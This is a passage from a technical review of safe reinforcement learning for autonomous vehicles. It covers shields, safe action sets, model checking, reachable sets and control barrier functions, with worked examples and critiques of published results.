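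A success rate alone is also not enough to judge this kind of system. The thesis presents the designer's ability to adjust the trade-off between completing lane changes and avoiding collisions as an advantage. A looser guard would raise the success rate of almost any merging algorithm, so a fair comparison needs both the success rate and the collision rate at the same setting. The thesis reports that collision avoidance improved too, which is evidence against a looser guard being the reason for the higher success rate, but without a number it is hard to say how strong that evidence is.

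### Exploring within safe distances

A state machine can also limit what an agent tries while it learns. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning-based Driving Policy Design for Autonomous Vehicles on Highways*, Nguyen and Han (2023) use Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each action in each state, and store the estimates in a table. Agents usually explore with the ε-greedy rule, taking a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimate. Nguyen and Han modify this rule in a layer above the state machine that guards the transitions.

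They describe a trade-off between ε and the safe-distance threshold. In an invented example with ε = 0.1 and five decisions a second, the agent takes a random action every two seconds on average, and some of these are lane changes. If the guard requires 60 metres to the nearest car in the target lane, the random lane changes do little harm, but in dense traffic the guard rarely allows a lane change and the agent learns almost nothing about making them. At 15 metres the agent gets plenty of practice, some of it in gaps that are too short. A designer who raises ε therefore needs a stricter threshold, but a very strict one wastes the extra exploration.

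In simulated traffic with uncertain behaviour, the system outperformed ordinary ε-greedy Q-learning and a version in which ε shrinks over time. Neither baseline appears to have had a safety layer, so the result suggests that restricting exploration helps, but it does not show that a state machine does this better than a simple gap rule would.

### Deriving the machine from a rule

In all these systems, the designer writes the modes and guards by hand and may get them wrong. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues instead compute the machine, which they call a shield, from the designer's safety rule and simplified model of the environment.

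The rule is a formula in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". Alshiekh and colleagues use a water tank as their running example. It holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve has to keep each new setting for at least three seconds. For opening, that part of the rule is

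G( (close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open) ).

With one step per second, this means whenever the valve is closed at one step and open at the next, it must stay open for two more steps. A rule of the same form could keep a car in its new lane for a few seconds after each lane change.

The computation has four steps:

1. An algorithm translates the rule into a state machine that keeps track of the relevant history and enters an error state when something breaks the rule.
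2. The designer provides the abstraction, a coarse model with finitely many states that covers everything the environment might do.
3. The algorithm combines the two into a game. At each turn, the environment picks the next observation and the controller picks an action. The algorithm removes every state from which the environment can force an error, and repeats this until nothing more drops out. The remaining states form the winning region.
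4. The shield permits an action only if it leads to a state in the winning region.

For the tank, the game has 602 states. The resulting shield stops the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. An opened valve must stay open for three seconds, and in the worst case 2 litres flow in each second and nothing flows out. The level would then rise from 93 litres to 99, but from 94 it would reach 100. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could then leave only 1. Both limits follow from the game; nobody wrote them into the rule. In the same way, a shield for a car heading towards a cliff makes it brake well before the edge, because the states in which braking no longer helps are outside the winning region.

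Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the rule at every step, both during and after training, and always permits at least one action. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible, meaning that it blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, that action could lead to a violation that no later action can reliably prevent.

These guarantees hold only if the abstraction covers the real environment. If the valve can let in 3 litres a second, more than the abstraction allows, opening it at 93 litres may overflow the tank. The construction counts any departure from the abstraction as a win for the controller, so the shield is not required to prevent anything after that. The minimal-interference proof also depends on the abstraction. At 94 litres the shield keeps the valve closed even if water is flowing out as fast as it would flow in.

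This makes traffic difficult to model. The designer has to decide how suddenly other drivers may stop, and as with the front car's braking in RSS, the choice is between excessive caution and a proof that may not hold. (Probabilistic model checking offers a compromise, since it takes into account how likely each event is.)

The paper's driving experiment avoids the problem because it has no other drivers. A small car learns to go clockwise round a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. Each step, it moves 3 pixels and turns by at most 7.5 degrees. The shield receives a signal when a wall is less than 60 pixels away. The car can turn 90 degrees while moving only about 23 pixels towards the wall, so the warning comes early enough. Computing the shield took two seconds. The shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

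### Switching back and forth

A guard with a single threshold can make a car start a manoeuvre, abandon it and start again. Suppose the lane-change mode opens when the time gap to the car behind in the target lane is at least 2.0 seconds and closes when it is less. (The time gap is the distance divided by the speed of the car behind.) At four successive decisions, the checker measures 1.5, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.2 seconds:

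| Measured time gap | One threshold, 2.0 s | Entry at 2.0 s, exit below 1.6 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | keep lane | keep lane |
| 2.1 s | change lane | change lane |
| 1.9 s | keep lane | change lane |
| 2.2 s | change lane | change lane |

With one threshold, the machine switches three times. At 25 m/s, the drop from 2.1 to 1.9 seconds equals five metres, which could come from a noisy sensor or from a driver closing at 5 m/s for one second. Using separate thresholds for entry and exit, known as hysteresis, makes the machine switch once and stay in the lane-change mode. Room thermostats use hysteresis so that the heating does not turn on and off every few seconds.

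The lower threshold has to be safe by itself, because the car may now continue its lane change with a gap of only 1.6 seconds, or 40 metres at 25 m/s. If the safety calculation requires 2.0 seconds, the designer should keep the exit threshold at 2.0 and raise the entry threshold, say to 2.4 seconds. But then the mode would not open at any of the four measurements, and the car would miss a gap that was probably good enough.

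A minimum duration, like the water valve's, also prevents rapid switching. A simple timer is risky because the car would have to continue its manoeuvre even if the gap closed. The tank's shield avoids this risk by opening the valve only if three seconds of inflow would be safe. The three-second rule makes the shield more restrictive, lowering the highest level at which it can open the valve from 97 litres to 93.

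When a car is between lanes, returning to its original lane may be more dangerous than completing the lane change. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026), if the policy requests a lane change while the car is between lanes, the system compares the cars behind it in both lanes. If only one of them is at a safe distance, the system chooses that lane. If neither is, it chooses the lane where the car behind is further away.

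To avoid the jolts and instability that can occur when a rule-based controller takes over from a learned policy, the same researchers use up to eleven neural networks, trained on different subsets of the possible actions. If the checker rejects one network's choice, the system switches to another network that lacks the rejected action.

### Deadlock, missing states and thresholds

The system of Yan and colleagues has a state machine with four states, for keeping or changing lane at safe or unsafe distances. The state machine determines only the reward, which increases as the policy gets closer to its desired speed in the safe states and is zero in the unsafe states. A separate table with sixteen rows does the checking, based on whether the distances to the cars ahead and behind are safe in the current lane and in the adjacent one.

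The table permits a lane change only if both distances in the adjacent lane are safe. It forbids speeding up and carrying on if the car ahead is too close, and slowing down if the car behind is too close. When both are too close and the adjacent lane is not free, these rules forbid every action. To avoid this deadlock, the table permits "carry on" and marks it as safe, although other rows forbid the same action because the car ahead is too close. The car has to do something, but "safe" here means only that the designers preferred this option.

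A shield computed from a rule would be meant to keep the car out of such a position, but in traffic this may be impossible because a tailgater can move up from behind at any time. If the rule requires a safe distance to the rear at every moment, and the abstraction includes tailgaters, the environment can always force a violation, so the winning region is empty and no shield exists. A workable rule can require only what the ego vehicle can control.

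A state machine can also get stuck while it still has permitted actions, if the guard on its next transition never becomes true. In ordinary on-ramp tests in the CARLA simulator, the system had no collisions and completed 89.8% of its merges, so about one drive in ten ended without a merge after at most 40 seconds. The checker may not have caused these failures, since a plain RL policy without one merged in only 59.3% of drives.

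Other failures occur in situations for which the designer provided no state. In ordinary three-lane traffic, the system had no collisions and averaged 7.34 m/s, with a limit of 10 m/s. Yan and colleagues then let cars in the adjacent lane force their way across when the ego vehicle came near, with a probability of at most one in nine per car. The average speed fell to 6.69 m/s, and 13.4% of drives ended in a collision. The table covers cars that are already straddling a line, but it has no input for a driver who is about to swerve. Until that driver starts to move, all four distances may be safe. Another mode for drivers who might swerve could help, but it would need a guard that can recognise them.

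Each added mode also requires someone to choose thresholds. The method of Yan and colleagues depends heavily on hand-written rules, although they present it as a way to avoid writing extensive ones. In a two-lane version of the test with forced lane changes, the complete system finished 92.9% of drives without a collision. That share fell to 37.7% when they removed some of the rules and the hand-written functions that translate lanes and vehicle positions into inputs for the table. One of these functions treats a car as straddling the lane line if one of its corners is within half a metre of the line. Removing the additional networks that supply alternatives to rejected actions lowered the share about as far, to 38.8%, while removing the state machine from the reward lowered it only to 87.1%.

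The simulator supplied the exact position and speed of every car, so measurement error could not push a value back and forth across these thresholds. With real sensors, a car whose corner is about half a metre from the line might count as straddling it at one decision and not at the next, and the list of permitted actions could change each time.

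## Checkers built on safe action sets

A checker with a safe action set computes the permitted actions from a model of how the traffic may develop. A designer who writes them by hand instead, as Yan and colleagues did in their sixteen-row table, has to anticipate every situation.

### Why a safe next step is not enough

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary queue 60 metres ahead. Once a second it chooses one of four accelerations: 2, 0, −2 or −4 m/s². None of them causes a collision within the next second, so a checker that looks one step ahead permits all four. But if the car holds its speed for that second, it will be 40 metres from the queue and will need 50 metres to stop. Even with the hardest braking from then on, it would hit the queue at about 9 m/s.

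An action is therefore safe only if a safe continuation exists afterwards. Control engineers capture this with the controlled-invariant set. This is a set C of collision-free states with the property that, from each of them, at least one action keeps the car inside C, whatever the other road users do within the model's assumptions. A car that starts in C can stay there indefinitely. The safe action set in state s is then

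A_safe(s) = { a : f(s, a, w) ∈ C for every w in W }

where f gives the next state and W contains everything the other road users might do during the step.

For the stationary queue, C consists of all states in which the distance is at least v²/8, the stopping distance when braking at 4 m/s². Braking at 4 m/s² for a second leaves the car 42 metres from the queue at 16 m/s, and it then needs 32 metres to stop. Braking at 2 m/s² leaves it 41 metres away at 18 m/s, and it then needs 40.5 metres. Only these two of the four actions keep the car in C. The RSS distance also defines a controlled-invariant set, for two moving cars in a lane, and the winning region of a shield is such a set for a model with finitely many states.

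Such a set is hard to compute when there are several road users. Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a brute-force search has to check every combination of their actions at every step. Three road users with four actions each have 64 joint actions, which form about 10¹⁸ sequences over ten steps.

The calculation is feasible for two vehicles. *DualShield* (2026) treats the encounter between the ego vehicle and one human-driven vehicle as a game in which the other driver makes the worst possible manoeuvre at every moment. The solution gives all the states from which the ego vehicle cannot prevent a collision, and the remaining states are provably safe. The calculation is slow, but it uses only the vehicles' relative position and motion, so the planner can compute the result once, store it, and look it up in any traffic scene.

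*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026) uses another shortcut, for drones. An action passes if every position it could lead to is free of obstacles and lies in the backward reachable set of the current state. This set contains the states from which the drone can get back to where it is now. If the drone was safe at launch, it always has a safe place to return to. A car on a motorway cannot go back to where it was a second ago, so driving checkers need a different kind of safe end state, such as a standstill or a safe following distance.

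### Keeping actions with a high probability of success

In traffic, a rule that excludes every possible collision can leave the car with no permitted action. Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, therefore limit the risk instead. Their checker permits an action if the car can still, with a probability above a threshold λ, reach its goal without a collision.

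A probabilistic model checker, a program that computes how likely a system is to satisfy a rule, works out these probabilities before training begins. It divides positions and speeds into a grid and uses a model that gives the probability T(s′ | s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. It assigns a success probability of 1 to the goal states and 0 to everything else, and then repeats the update

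P(s, a) ← Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max P(s′, a′)

until the values stop changing. The sum runs over all next states s′ and the maximum over all next actions a′. Collision states keep the value 0, because a drive ends there. The final P(s, a) is the probability of success if the car takes action a now and the safest available action at every later step.

Suppose the result in some state is 0.999 for braking, 0.98 for holding speed and 0.90 for accelerating:

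| Threshold λ | Safe action set |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | brake, hold |
| 0.995 | brake |
| 0.9995 | empty |

When the set is empty, the car takes the action with the highest probability of avoiding a collision, which in this example is braking. The risk of collision is then 1 in 1,000, twice what the threshold allows.

Bouton and colleagues tested the method on a left turn at a junction without traffic lights, with a threshold of 0.9999. The ego vehicle's possible actions were the four accelerations from the example above. The researchers compared the constrained RL policy with ordinary RL, a hand-written rule, and an agent that picked at random from the safe action set. The table gives the collision rate and the average number of time steps to reach the goal, from 10,000 simulations.

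| Policy | One pedestrian | One car | Car and pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random safe actions | 0%, 77.1 steps | 0%, 76.3 steps | 0%, 87.3 steps |
| Hand-written rule | 0.05%, 41.8 steps | 2.18%, 26.6 steps | 3.62%, 42.1 steps |
| Ordinary RL | 0.63%, 22.7 steps | 0.20%, 14.8 steps | 0.96%, 22.2 steps |
| Constrained RL | 0%, 17.2 steps | 0%, 22.4 steps | 0%, 28.5 steps |

The random agent has learned nothing, so its lack of collisions must be due to the safe action set alone. It is also very slow, and training cut the crossing time by about two thirds or more without adding any collisions. Compared with ordinary RL, the constrained policy took 52% longer with one car and 28% longer with a car and a pedestrian, but it was 24% faster with only a pedestrian. The ordinary policy needs a collision penalty, which may have made it hesitate at the crosswalk. At a penalty of 5, five times the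 reward for reaching the goal, it never left its starting position. The constrained policy needs no such penalty, and Bouton and colleagues found that it reached combinations of speed and safety that could not be achieved by tuning the penalty.

They also state that the trained policy satisfies the rule with the chosen confidence. This claim is too strong, because P(s, a) assumes that the car takes the safest action at every later step, while the policy may take any permitted one. At a threshold of 0.95, the policy could take an action with an avoidable 4% risk at every decision and still pass the check each time. After ten such decisions, the probability of no collision would be 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%. The effect is much smaller at the study's threshold, where 28 decisions with a risk of 1 in 10,000 each add up to at most about 0.3%. The measured result was better, with no collisions in 10,000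 runs, although this is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03%.

These numbers also depend on the traffic model. The simulated car followed fixed rules with some random variation, and the model checker needs the probabilities of such movements as input. The checker's predictions therefore came close to the best case, as in the merging experiment of Liu and colleagues. Bouton and colleagues say the model has to be conservative for the result to hold on a real road.

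### Grids and crowded junctions

The junction grid has steps of 2 metres and 2 m/s for vehicles, and 1 m/s for pedestrians. This gives 204 states for the ego vehicle, 793 for the other car and 145 for the pedestrian, or about 23 million combinations. Adding another car would multiply the 23 million by 793, to nearly 19 billion. Halving all the steps instead would multiply the 23 million by about 64, to 1.5 billion.

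A coarse grid causes errors because the true state usually lies between grid points, so the checker takes a weighted average of the probabilities at the neighbouring points. With a threshold of 0.9999, this makes the checker conservative near the edge of the safe region. If a neighbour with a weight of one tenth has a success probability of 0.99, the average cannot exceed 0.999 and the checker rejects the action. The grid also distorts the predicted movements, which can make an action look safer or more dangerous than it is. Bouton and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold to compensate, though this rejects more actions.

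To avoid the full grid, the first study computed one safe action set for the car and one for the pedestrian and kept only the actions in both. Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) extended this idea in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* by solving the 23-million-state problem with one car and one pedestrian, then applying the solution to every car-pedestrian pair in the scene. An action's success probability in the whole scene is its lowest value across all pairs. The checker always includes one extra car and one extra pedestrian that may be out of sight, for instance behind a building.

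With one pedestrian and up to seven cars, the policy and checker finished within the 0.1-second decision interval. The number of lookups is the number of cars multiplied by the number of pedestrians and the number of obstacles that block the view, so with seven cars, five pedestrians require five times as many lookups as one. Bouton and colleagues propose parallel computation or making decisions every half second.

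They also warn that taking the lowest value can be too conservative in a crowd. It can also be too permissive. If ten cars each pose an independent collision risk of 1 in 10,000, the lowest value is 0.9999, but the chance of avoiding all ten is only about 0.999. An action can also pass the check for one car because the ego vehicle could brake later, and for another because it could accelerate later, even though it cannot do both.

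No policy that used the model checker had a collision in 10,000 simulated runs, even with noisy sensors and blocked views. In the busiest test, with a steady flow of cars and pedestrians, the constrained RL policy took about as long as ordinary RL and roughly half as long as the hand-written rule. The small delay in heavy traffic is encouraging, but the simulated drivers again followed a policy that the researchers had written.

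### Checking every position another car could reach

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff (2020) of the Technical University of Munich check a planned lane change against every position that another vehicle could occupy, without using probabilities. They predict these positions from physical limits on acceleration and a few traffic rules, such as the ban on driving backwards on a motorway. The possible positions at each moment form a reachable set, which contains the vehicle's true position as long as the assumptions hold.

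These sets grow quickly. If another car can brake or accelerate at 8 m/s², its possible positions after one second cover a stretch of 8 metres plus the length of the car. After 2.7 seconds, the length of the planned trajectories in the study, the 8 metres grows to about 58. Assuming tighter limits on braking and acceleration would shrink the stretch, but the check would not cover a driver who exceeds them, as with the front car's braking in RSS.

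For each action, the checker goes through these steps:

1. A planner generates possible trajectories for the action (a lane change takes 2 seconds) and selects the best one that the car can physically follow.
2. The checker adds full braking to the end of the trajectory.
3. It compares the space the ego vehicle would occupy with the reachable sets of all the other vehicles, for every time interval.
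4. If they never overlap and the car ends in a state that it can keep safe from then on, the action passes.

The added braking shows that a safe continuation exists, so the checker doesn't have to compute the whole controlled-invariant set. The car never carries out this braking. If no action passes, a separate cruise controller takes over, and the researchers rely on a proof that it keeps a safe distance indefinitely.

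They trained and tested the policy on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, with 5.1 hours of traffic from six locations. For each task they removed one car from a recording of about 12 seconds and gave the ego vehicle its starting position. To succeed, the ego vehicle had to reach the place where the removed car had ended up. They trained two kinds of neural network, an ordinary one and one with a memory for earlier observations, each with and without the checker:

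| System | Collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no checker | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| Network with memory, no checker | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| Ordinary network with checker | 0.0% | 75.4% |
| Network with memory and checker | 0.0% | 87.5% |

The checker lowered the success rate by 7.5 percentage points with the memory network and by almost 22 with the ordinary one. Krasowski and colleagues call the ability to reach the goal "comparable", which fits the first figure better than the second. The average speeds were almost the same as those of the human drivers, so most of the failures do not come from slow driving. A car can fail the task by staying in its lane when the human driver changed lanes.

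With the checker, training took one million steps instead of three million and caused no collisions. But the policies learned to rely on it and collided in 23% and 27% of the test scenarios when it was switched off. Policies trained without the checker and then tested with it reached the goal in 87% of scenarios, as often as the best policy trained with it. The loss of progress therefore seems to come from the checker's restrictions during the drive, and training under them made the loss worse only for the ordinary network.

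Two details of the test affect what these numbers mean. The other cars follow their recorded paths and cannot react, so the study excludes collisions in which one of them drives into the ego vehicle. The lack of reaction may also understate success, because a real driver might have made room. The formula for safe distances, which the study uses in the reward and to count violations, assumes that all cars can brake at 11.5 m/s² and that the ego vehicle reacts within 0.32 seconds. An ordinary car brakes less hard than that on a dry road, and much less hard on a wet one. When both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, the formula gives a safe distance of only 8 metres.

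With the checker, a training step took an average of 5.46 seconds instead of 0.112, about 49 times as long, because the program had to generate and check trajectories for all the actions instead of one. Training needed only a third as many steps, so these figures are consistent with the 16-fold increase in training time that the researchers report. They consider a faster implementation necessary before the method can protect a real vehicle.

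### Set-based prediction in the city

Junctions were much harder. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* (Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff) extended the method to 63 actions, each combining one of three lane options, one of three directions at the next junction and one of seven accelerations. For driving in a lane, the checker uses an "invariably safe braking set", the set of positions and speeds at which the car respects the speed limit and keeps a safe distance from every vehicle ahead.

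At a junction, the checker finds the conflict zones where another vehicle's possible routes cross the planned one. It treats a zone as closed from the moment the other vehicle could first reach it. A car that has already entered the junction cannot simply stop there, so every plan ends in a prepared manoeuvre, either braking to a standstill or accelerating as hard as possible until the car has left the junction and then braking.

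The researchers used recordings of three junctions in Aachen and also tested the lane check and the junction check separately. The table gives the share of test drives that reached the goal, with the collision rate in brackets.

| Checks in use | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 65.9% (4.1%) | 44.4% (7.2%) | 75.0% (1.4%) |
| Lane only | 75.8% (1.9%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 71.2% (2.4%) |
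| Junction only | 43.3% (4.5%) | 30.4% (4.9%) | 51.7% (2.4%) |
| Both | 29.9% (0.0%) | 25.3% (0.0%) | 28.8% (0.0%) |

Only the two checks together prevented all collisions caused by the ego vehicle, but they reduced success to between 25% and 30%. Most of this drop comes from the junction check, which has to allow for any car that could physically enter the conflict zone, even one that would have to give way. At two of the three junctions, the lane check raised success by about 10 percentage points and reduced collisions, so removing bad options can help a policy learn.

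The test was also easier than real city traffic. It left out pedestrians and cyclists, assumed a clear view of every vehicle and excluded a fourth, more complex junction, where the car with the checker mostly stood still. Krasowski and colleagues expect that adding traffic rules to the prediction would make the car less cautious, though the guarantee would then cover only drivers who obey those rules.

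Krasowski (2024) writes in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* that if the definition of safety is too loose, the checker may be able to verify only trivially safe actions, such as standing still at an urban junction. She also says the Munich group computes safe actions during the drive because verifying a finished policy in advance would mean checking it in every traffic situation that could arise, and repeating the process after every change to the policy.

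### Assuming that drivers keep doing one thing

Isele and colleagues, at the Honda Research Institute, greatly reduced the computation needed for prediction. They assume that each road user carries out one high-level action over the prediction horizon, such as "continue at this speed" or "turn left", with some variation in how it is carried out. The number of cases to check then no longer grows exponentially with the horizon. If the checker considers only each road user's most likely action, the computation grows in proportion to the number of road users times the number of steps.

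The experiment is a left turn at a junction without signs or traffic lights. The ego vehicle can wait or set off at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 m/s². The checker predicts that the other cars keep their current speed, and it surrounds each predicted position with a margin. The margin starts at 2 metres and grows with the square of the time, at a rate fitted to recorded prediction errors. The checker removes any action for which the ego vehicle's region overlaps another car's before the turn is complete. If no action remains, the ego vehicle waits.

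The margin has to cover everything the constant-speed assumption leaves out. A car 60 metres away and travelling at 12 m/s will arrive in 5 seconds if it keeps its speed. If the driver accelerates at 2 m/s², it will arrive in 3.8 seconds, and after 5 seconds it will be 25 metres further along than predicted. A margin wide enough for this also rules out gaps in front of drivers who don't intend to accelerate.

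Isele and colleagues derive a guarantee from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its average, whatever its distribution. They calculate that a car has at most a 1/(2k²) chance of straying more than k standard deviations in the dangerous direction. This is half the usual bound, and the halving is valid if the errors are symmetric. They aimed for a margin of six standard deviations, which gives a bound of 1.4% per car. Guaranteeing a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 would require a margin of about 71 standard deviations. The true risk may be far lower than the bound. It would be about one in a billion at six standard deviations if driving errors were normally distributed, but they need not be. The researchers acknowledge that their guarantee is weaker than others and does not cover adversarial drivers.

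A policy that learned to keep its distance from other cars had no collisions during 20,000 simulated turns of training. It also chose well among the actions in the safe set. After about 7,000 turns, it had stopped passing within 10 metres of other cars, and it often waited a little longer than necessary when traffic was light. A rule-based driver with a larger fixed margin did much worse. The share of turns that the policy failed to complete in time increased during training, but this measure leaves out the wait before the checker first found a safe action, because the 20-second limit started only then.

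Each of these teams built its own test, so their results do not show which method is best. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that most studies of masking use simulators without realistic vehicles, or fixed masks that ignore the current state. It found no earlier study that compared state-dependent masks in a high-fidelity driving simulator.

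### When no action passes

Inside a true controlled-invariant set, the safe action set is never empty. Real checkers work with approximations, so their safe action sets can be empty for several reasons. The threshold may be stricter than any action can satisfy, as in the example with 0.9995. In dense traffic, the reachable sets of other cars may fill all the free space. If the checker uses a separate safe action set for each road user, the sets may each contain actions but have none in common, which is the same kind of deadlock as in Yan and colleagues' table.

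When no new action passes the check, the car's response determines how much of the safety guarantee still holds. In the urban system from Munich, the car carries out the manoeuvre prepared with its last approved plan. The checker verified that manoeuvre together with the plan, so the car remains safe under the same assumptions. Preparing a manoeuvre for every plan also gives the checker time to finish its next calculation.

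The model checker of Bouton and colleagues picks the action with the highest success probability, which may still be low. In their first junction study, they used hard braking when the combined set was empty, because braking was always safe in that scenario. Hard braking might not be safe on a motorway with another car close behind. Isele's car waits at the edge of the junction, which is safe as long as it has not yet set off.

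*Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem on several time scales. One policy chooses a lane and a target point, and a faster one controls the car on the way there. The slower policy offers one target point for each of up to three lanes. The checker keeps the targets whose risk score is below a threshold, and the policy chooses the one with the highest expected reward. If all of them exceed the threshold, the least risky one is used. During training, the researchers gradually increase the weight of the risk score so that the policy does not become overcautious early on.

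The lower level is less strict. If the risk there exceeds the threshold, the system compares the policy's command with one from a conservative controller and executes the one with the higher estimated reward. The policy's original command can still be executed, so safety depends on whether the network has learned to assign a higher expected reward to the conservative command.

In some scenes, the car has no safe path even from its starting position. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) proposes to check for this by searching a model of the scene for a path that avoids collisions and stays on the road. If none exists, training cannot produce a safe policy, and the designer has to change the task or the scene.

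### Safety as a learned constraint

Hu and colleagues cite the 2023 method of Gu and colleagues as their example of a safe action set, but that method instead makes safety a constraint in the learning problem. The policy generates driving goals for a motion planner, and a learnable module adjusts the strength of the constraint. Gu and colleagues contrast their method with those that add a post-processing module to remove unsafe goals.

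Constrained RL usually maximises the reward while keeping the expected total cost, for example the cost of getting too close to other cars, below a limit d. The algorithm subtracts λ · (cost − d) from the policy's objective. (This λ is unrelated to the threshold of the model checker.) During training, it raises λ when the cost exceeds the limit and lowers λ when the cost is below it. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this limit applies to a whole trajectory and does not protect each state. For example, a policy can meet an average cost limit of 0.1 with a cost of 0 in nine equally common situations and 1 in the tenth.

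Gu and colleagues want every state to satisfy the constraint. Since traffic has infinitely many states, no algorithm can store a multiplier for each one. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) uses a neural network to compute a multiplier λ(s) from the current state, so the penalty for unsafe behaviour can be large beside a lorry and small on an empty road. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) lists this method alongside a safety layer that projects each unsafe action onto a permitted region. The multiplier shapes the policy during training, while the safety layer changes individual actions as the car drives.

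A learned constraint needs no grid or reachable sets during the drive, so it avoids most of the computing time. But it does not list the safe actions, and a network error can reach the car unless a separate checker inspects the result. Gu and colleagues report safer driving in interactive highway scenes and better decisions in congestion, both in simulation. Their study therefore gives little support to Hu and colleagues' claim that safe action sets reduce performance. The Stanford and Munich studies are better evidence for it, with losses ranging from none to more than half of all successful drives.

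Newer work combines learned constraints with controlled-invariant sets. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) trains a network on recordings of extreme driving to estimate which states still allow the car to avoid a collision. This estimate constrains the policy while it learns emergency manoeuvres. This constraint made training more stable and the policy safer than one based only on the current distance to obstacles. The method has not yet been extended to moving obstacles or to traffic with several road users.

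## Replacing rejected actions and learning from the result

A safe action set may contain many actions, so a rejected action can have more than one possible replacement. Suppose the policy outputs an acceleration of +2 m/s² when the checker permits only −4 to +0.5 m/s². Masking, substitution and projection are three ways to produce a permitted value instead. The choice between them also affects training, because the learner then learns from the results of actions that its policy did not output.

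### One request, three corrections

Masking removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Suppose the policy picks from four accelerations, and its network gives them these probabilities in the current state:

| Acceleration | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| −4 m/s² | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| −2 m/s² | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| 0 m/s² | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| +2 m/s² | 0.60 | 0 |

The checker tests all four options and sets the probability of +2 to zero. It then divides the other probabilities by their sum, 0.4, so that they add up to 1 again. If the policy instead picks the action with the highest estimated long-term reward, it chooses only among the safe actions. In training, the learner has to apply the same restriction when it estimates the value of the next state. Otherwise its estimate would include rewards from actions the car can never take.

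With substitution, the policy can choose any action, and the checker tests only that action. If it is unsafe, a separate rule replaces it. The rule may always brake at 4 m/s², draw a random value from the safe range (−1.75 m/s² on average), or choose the option with the most room, as Liu and colleagues do. None of these rules depends on how far the requested action was from being safe. With the braking rule, a request for +0.6 m/s² leads to the same hard braking as a request for +2 m/s².

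Projection finds the safe action closest to the proposed one, a_p:

minimise (a − a_p)² subject to a being safe.

For a request of +2, the squared distances to −4, 0 and +0.5 are 36, 4 and 2.25, so the car accelerates at 0.5 m/s². A request for +0.6 also becomes +0.5, a much smaller correction.

If the safe range is correct, all three methods are equally safe at this step, but they need different amounts of computation. Substituting a fixed fallback requires a single check, while masking requires one for every option. Projection requires solving an optimisation problem and measuring the distance between actions, which has no obvious definition for actions such as "move left" and "slow down".

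The methods also produce different training experience. If the policy's requests are normally distributed around +2 with a standard deviation of 1, about 93% of them exceed the limit. Projection turns each of these into +0.5, so the learner gets little data on what happens at 0 or −1. Random substitution spreads them evenly over the safe range.

### Control barrier functions

To solve the projection problem, the program needs the safe range as a formula. One way to get it is a control barrier function h(x), which is zero or positive when the state x is safe and negative when it is not. The car may only take actions for which

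ḣ(x, a) ≥ −γ h(x),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and γ is a positive constant. Far inside the safe region, h may fall quickly. At the edge, where h is zero, it may not fall at all, so the car cannot cross. If such an action always exists, the safe states form a controlled-invariant set.

Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, uses this condition for motorway driving. For the car ahead, the function is

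h = d − (v² − v_f²) / (2b),

where d is the gap, v the ego vehicle's speed, v_f the front car's speed and b the hardest braking of both cars. It is the gap minus the RSS distance with no response time. Wang assumes the worst case for other vehicles, which here means that the front car brakes at b. The gap then changes at a rate of v_f − v, the ego vehicle's stopping distance at va/b and the front car's at −v_f. Together these give ḣ = −v(1 + a/b), and the condition becomes

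a ≤ b (γh/v − 1).

With v = 20 m/s, b = 4 m/s² and γ = 3 (Wang's default inside the safe region), the limits are:

| Room left, h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|
| 10 m | +2 m/s² |
| 7.5 m | +0.5 m/s² |
| 5 m | −1 m/s² |
| 0 m | −4 m/s² |

The second row gives the safe range from the example. The limit tightens gradually as the room shrinks, so the car starts slowing before it has to brake hard.

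A smaller γ makes the driving more cautious but may leave no permitted action. At 7.5 metres, γ = 1 would require braking at 2.5 m/s², while γ = 5 would permit acceleration at 3.5 m/s². Wang limits γ to at most one divided by the length of a time step, because a larger value could let the car cross the edge within a single step.

Because h leaves out the response time, it equals the gap when both cars travel at the same speed. The example therefore allows a car at 20 m/s to speed up slightly when it is only 7.5 metres behind another, which a human driver would call tailgating.

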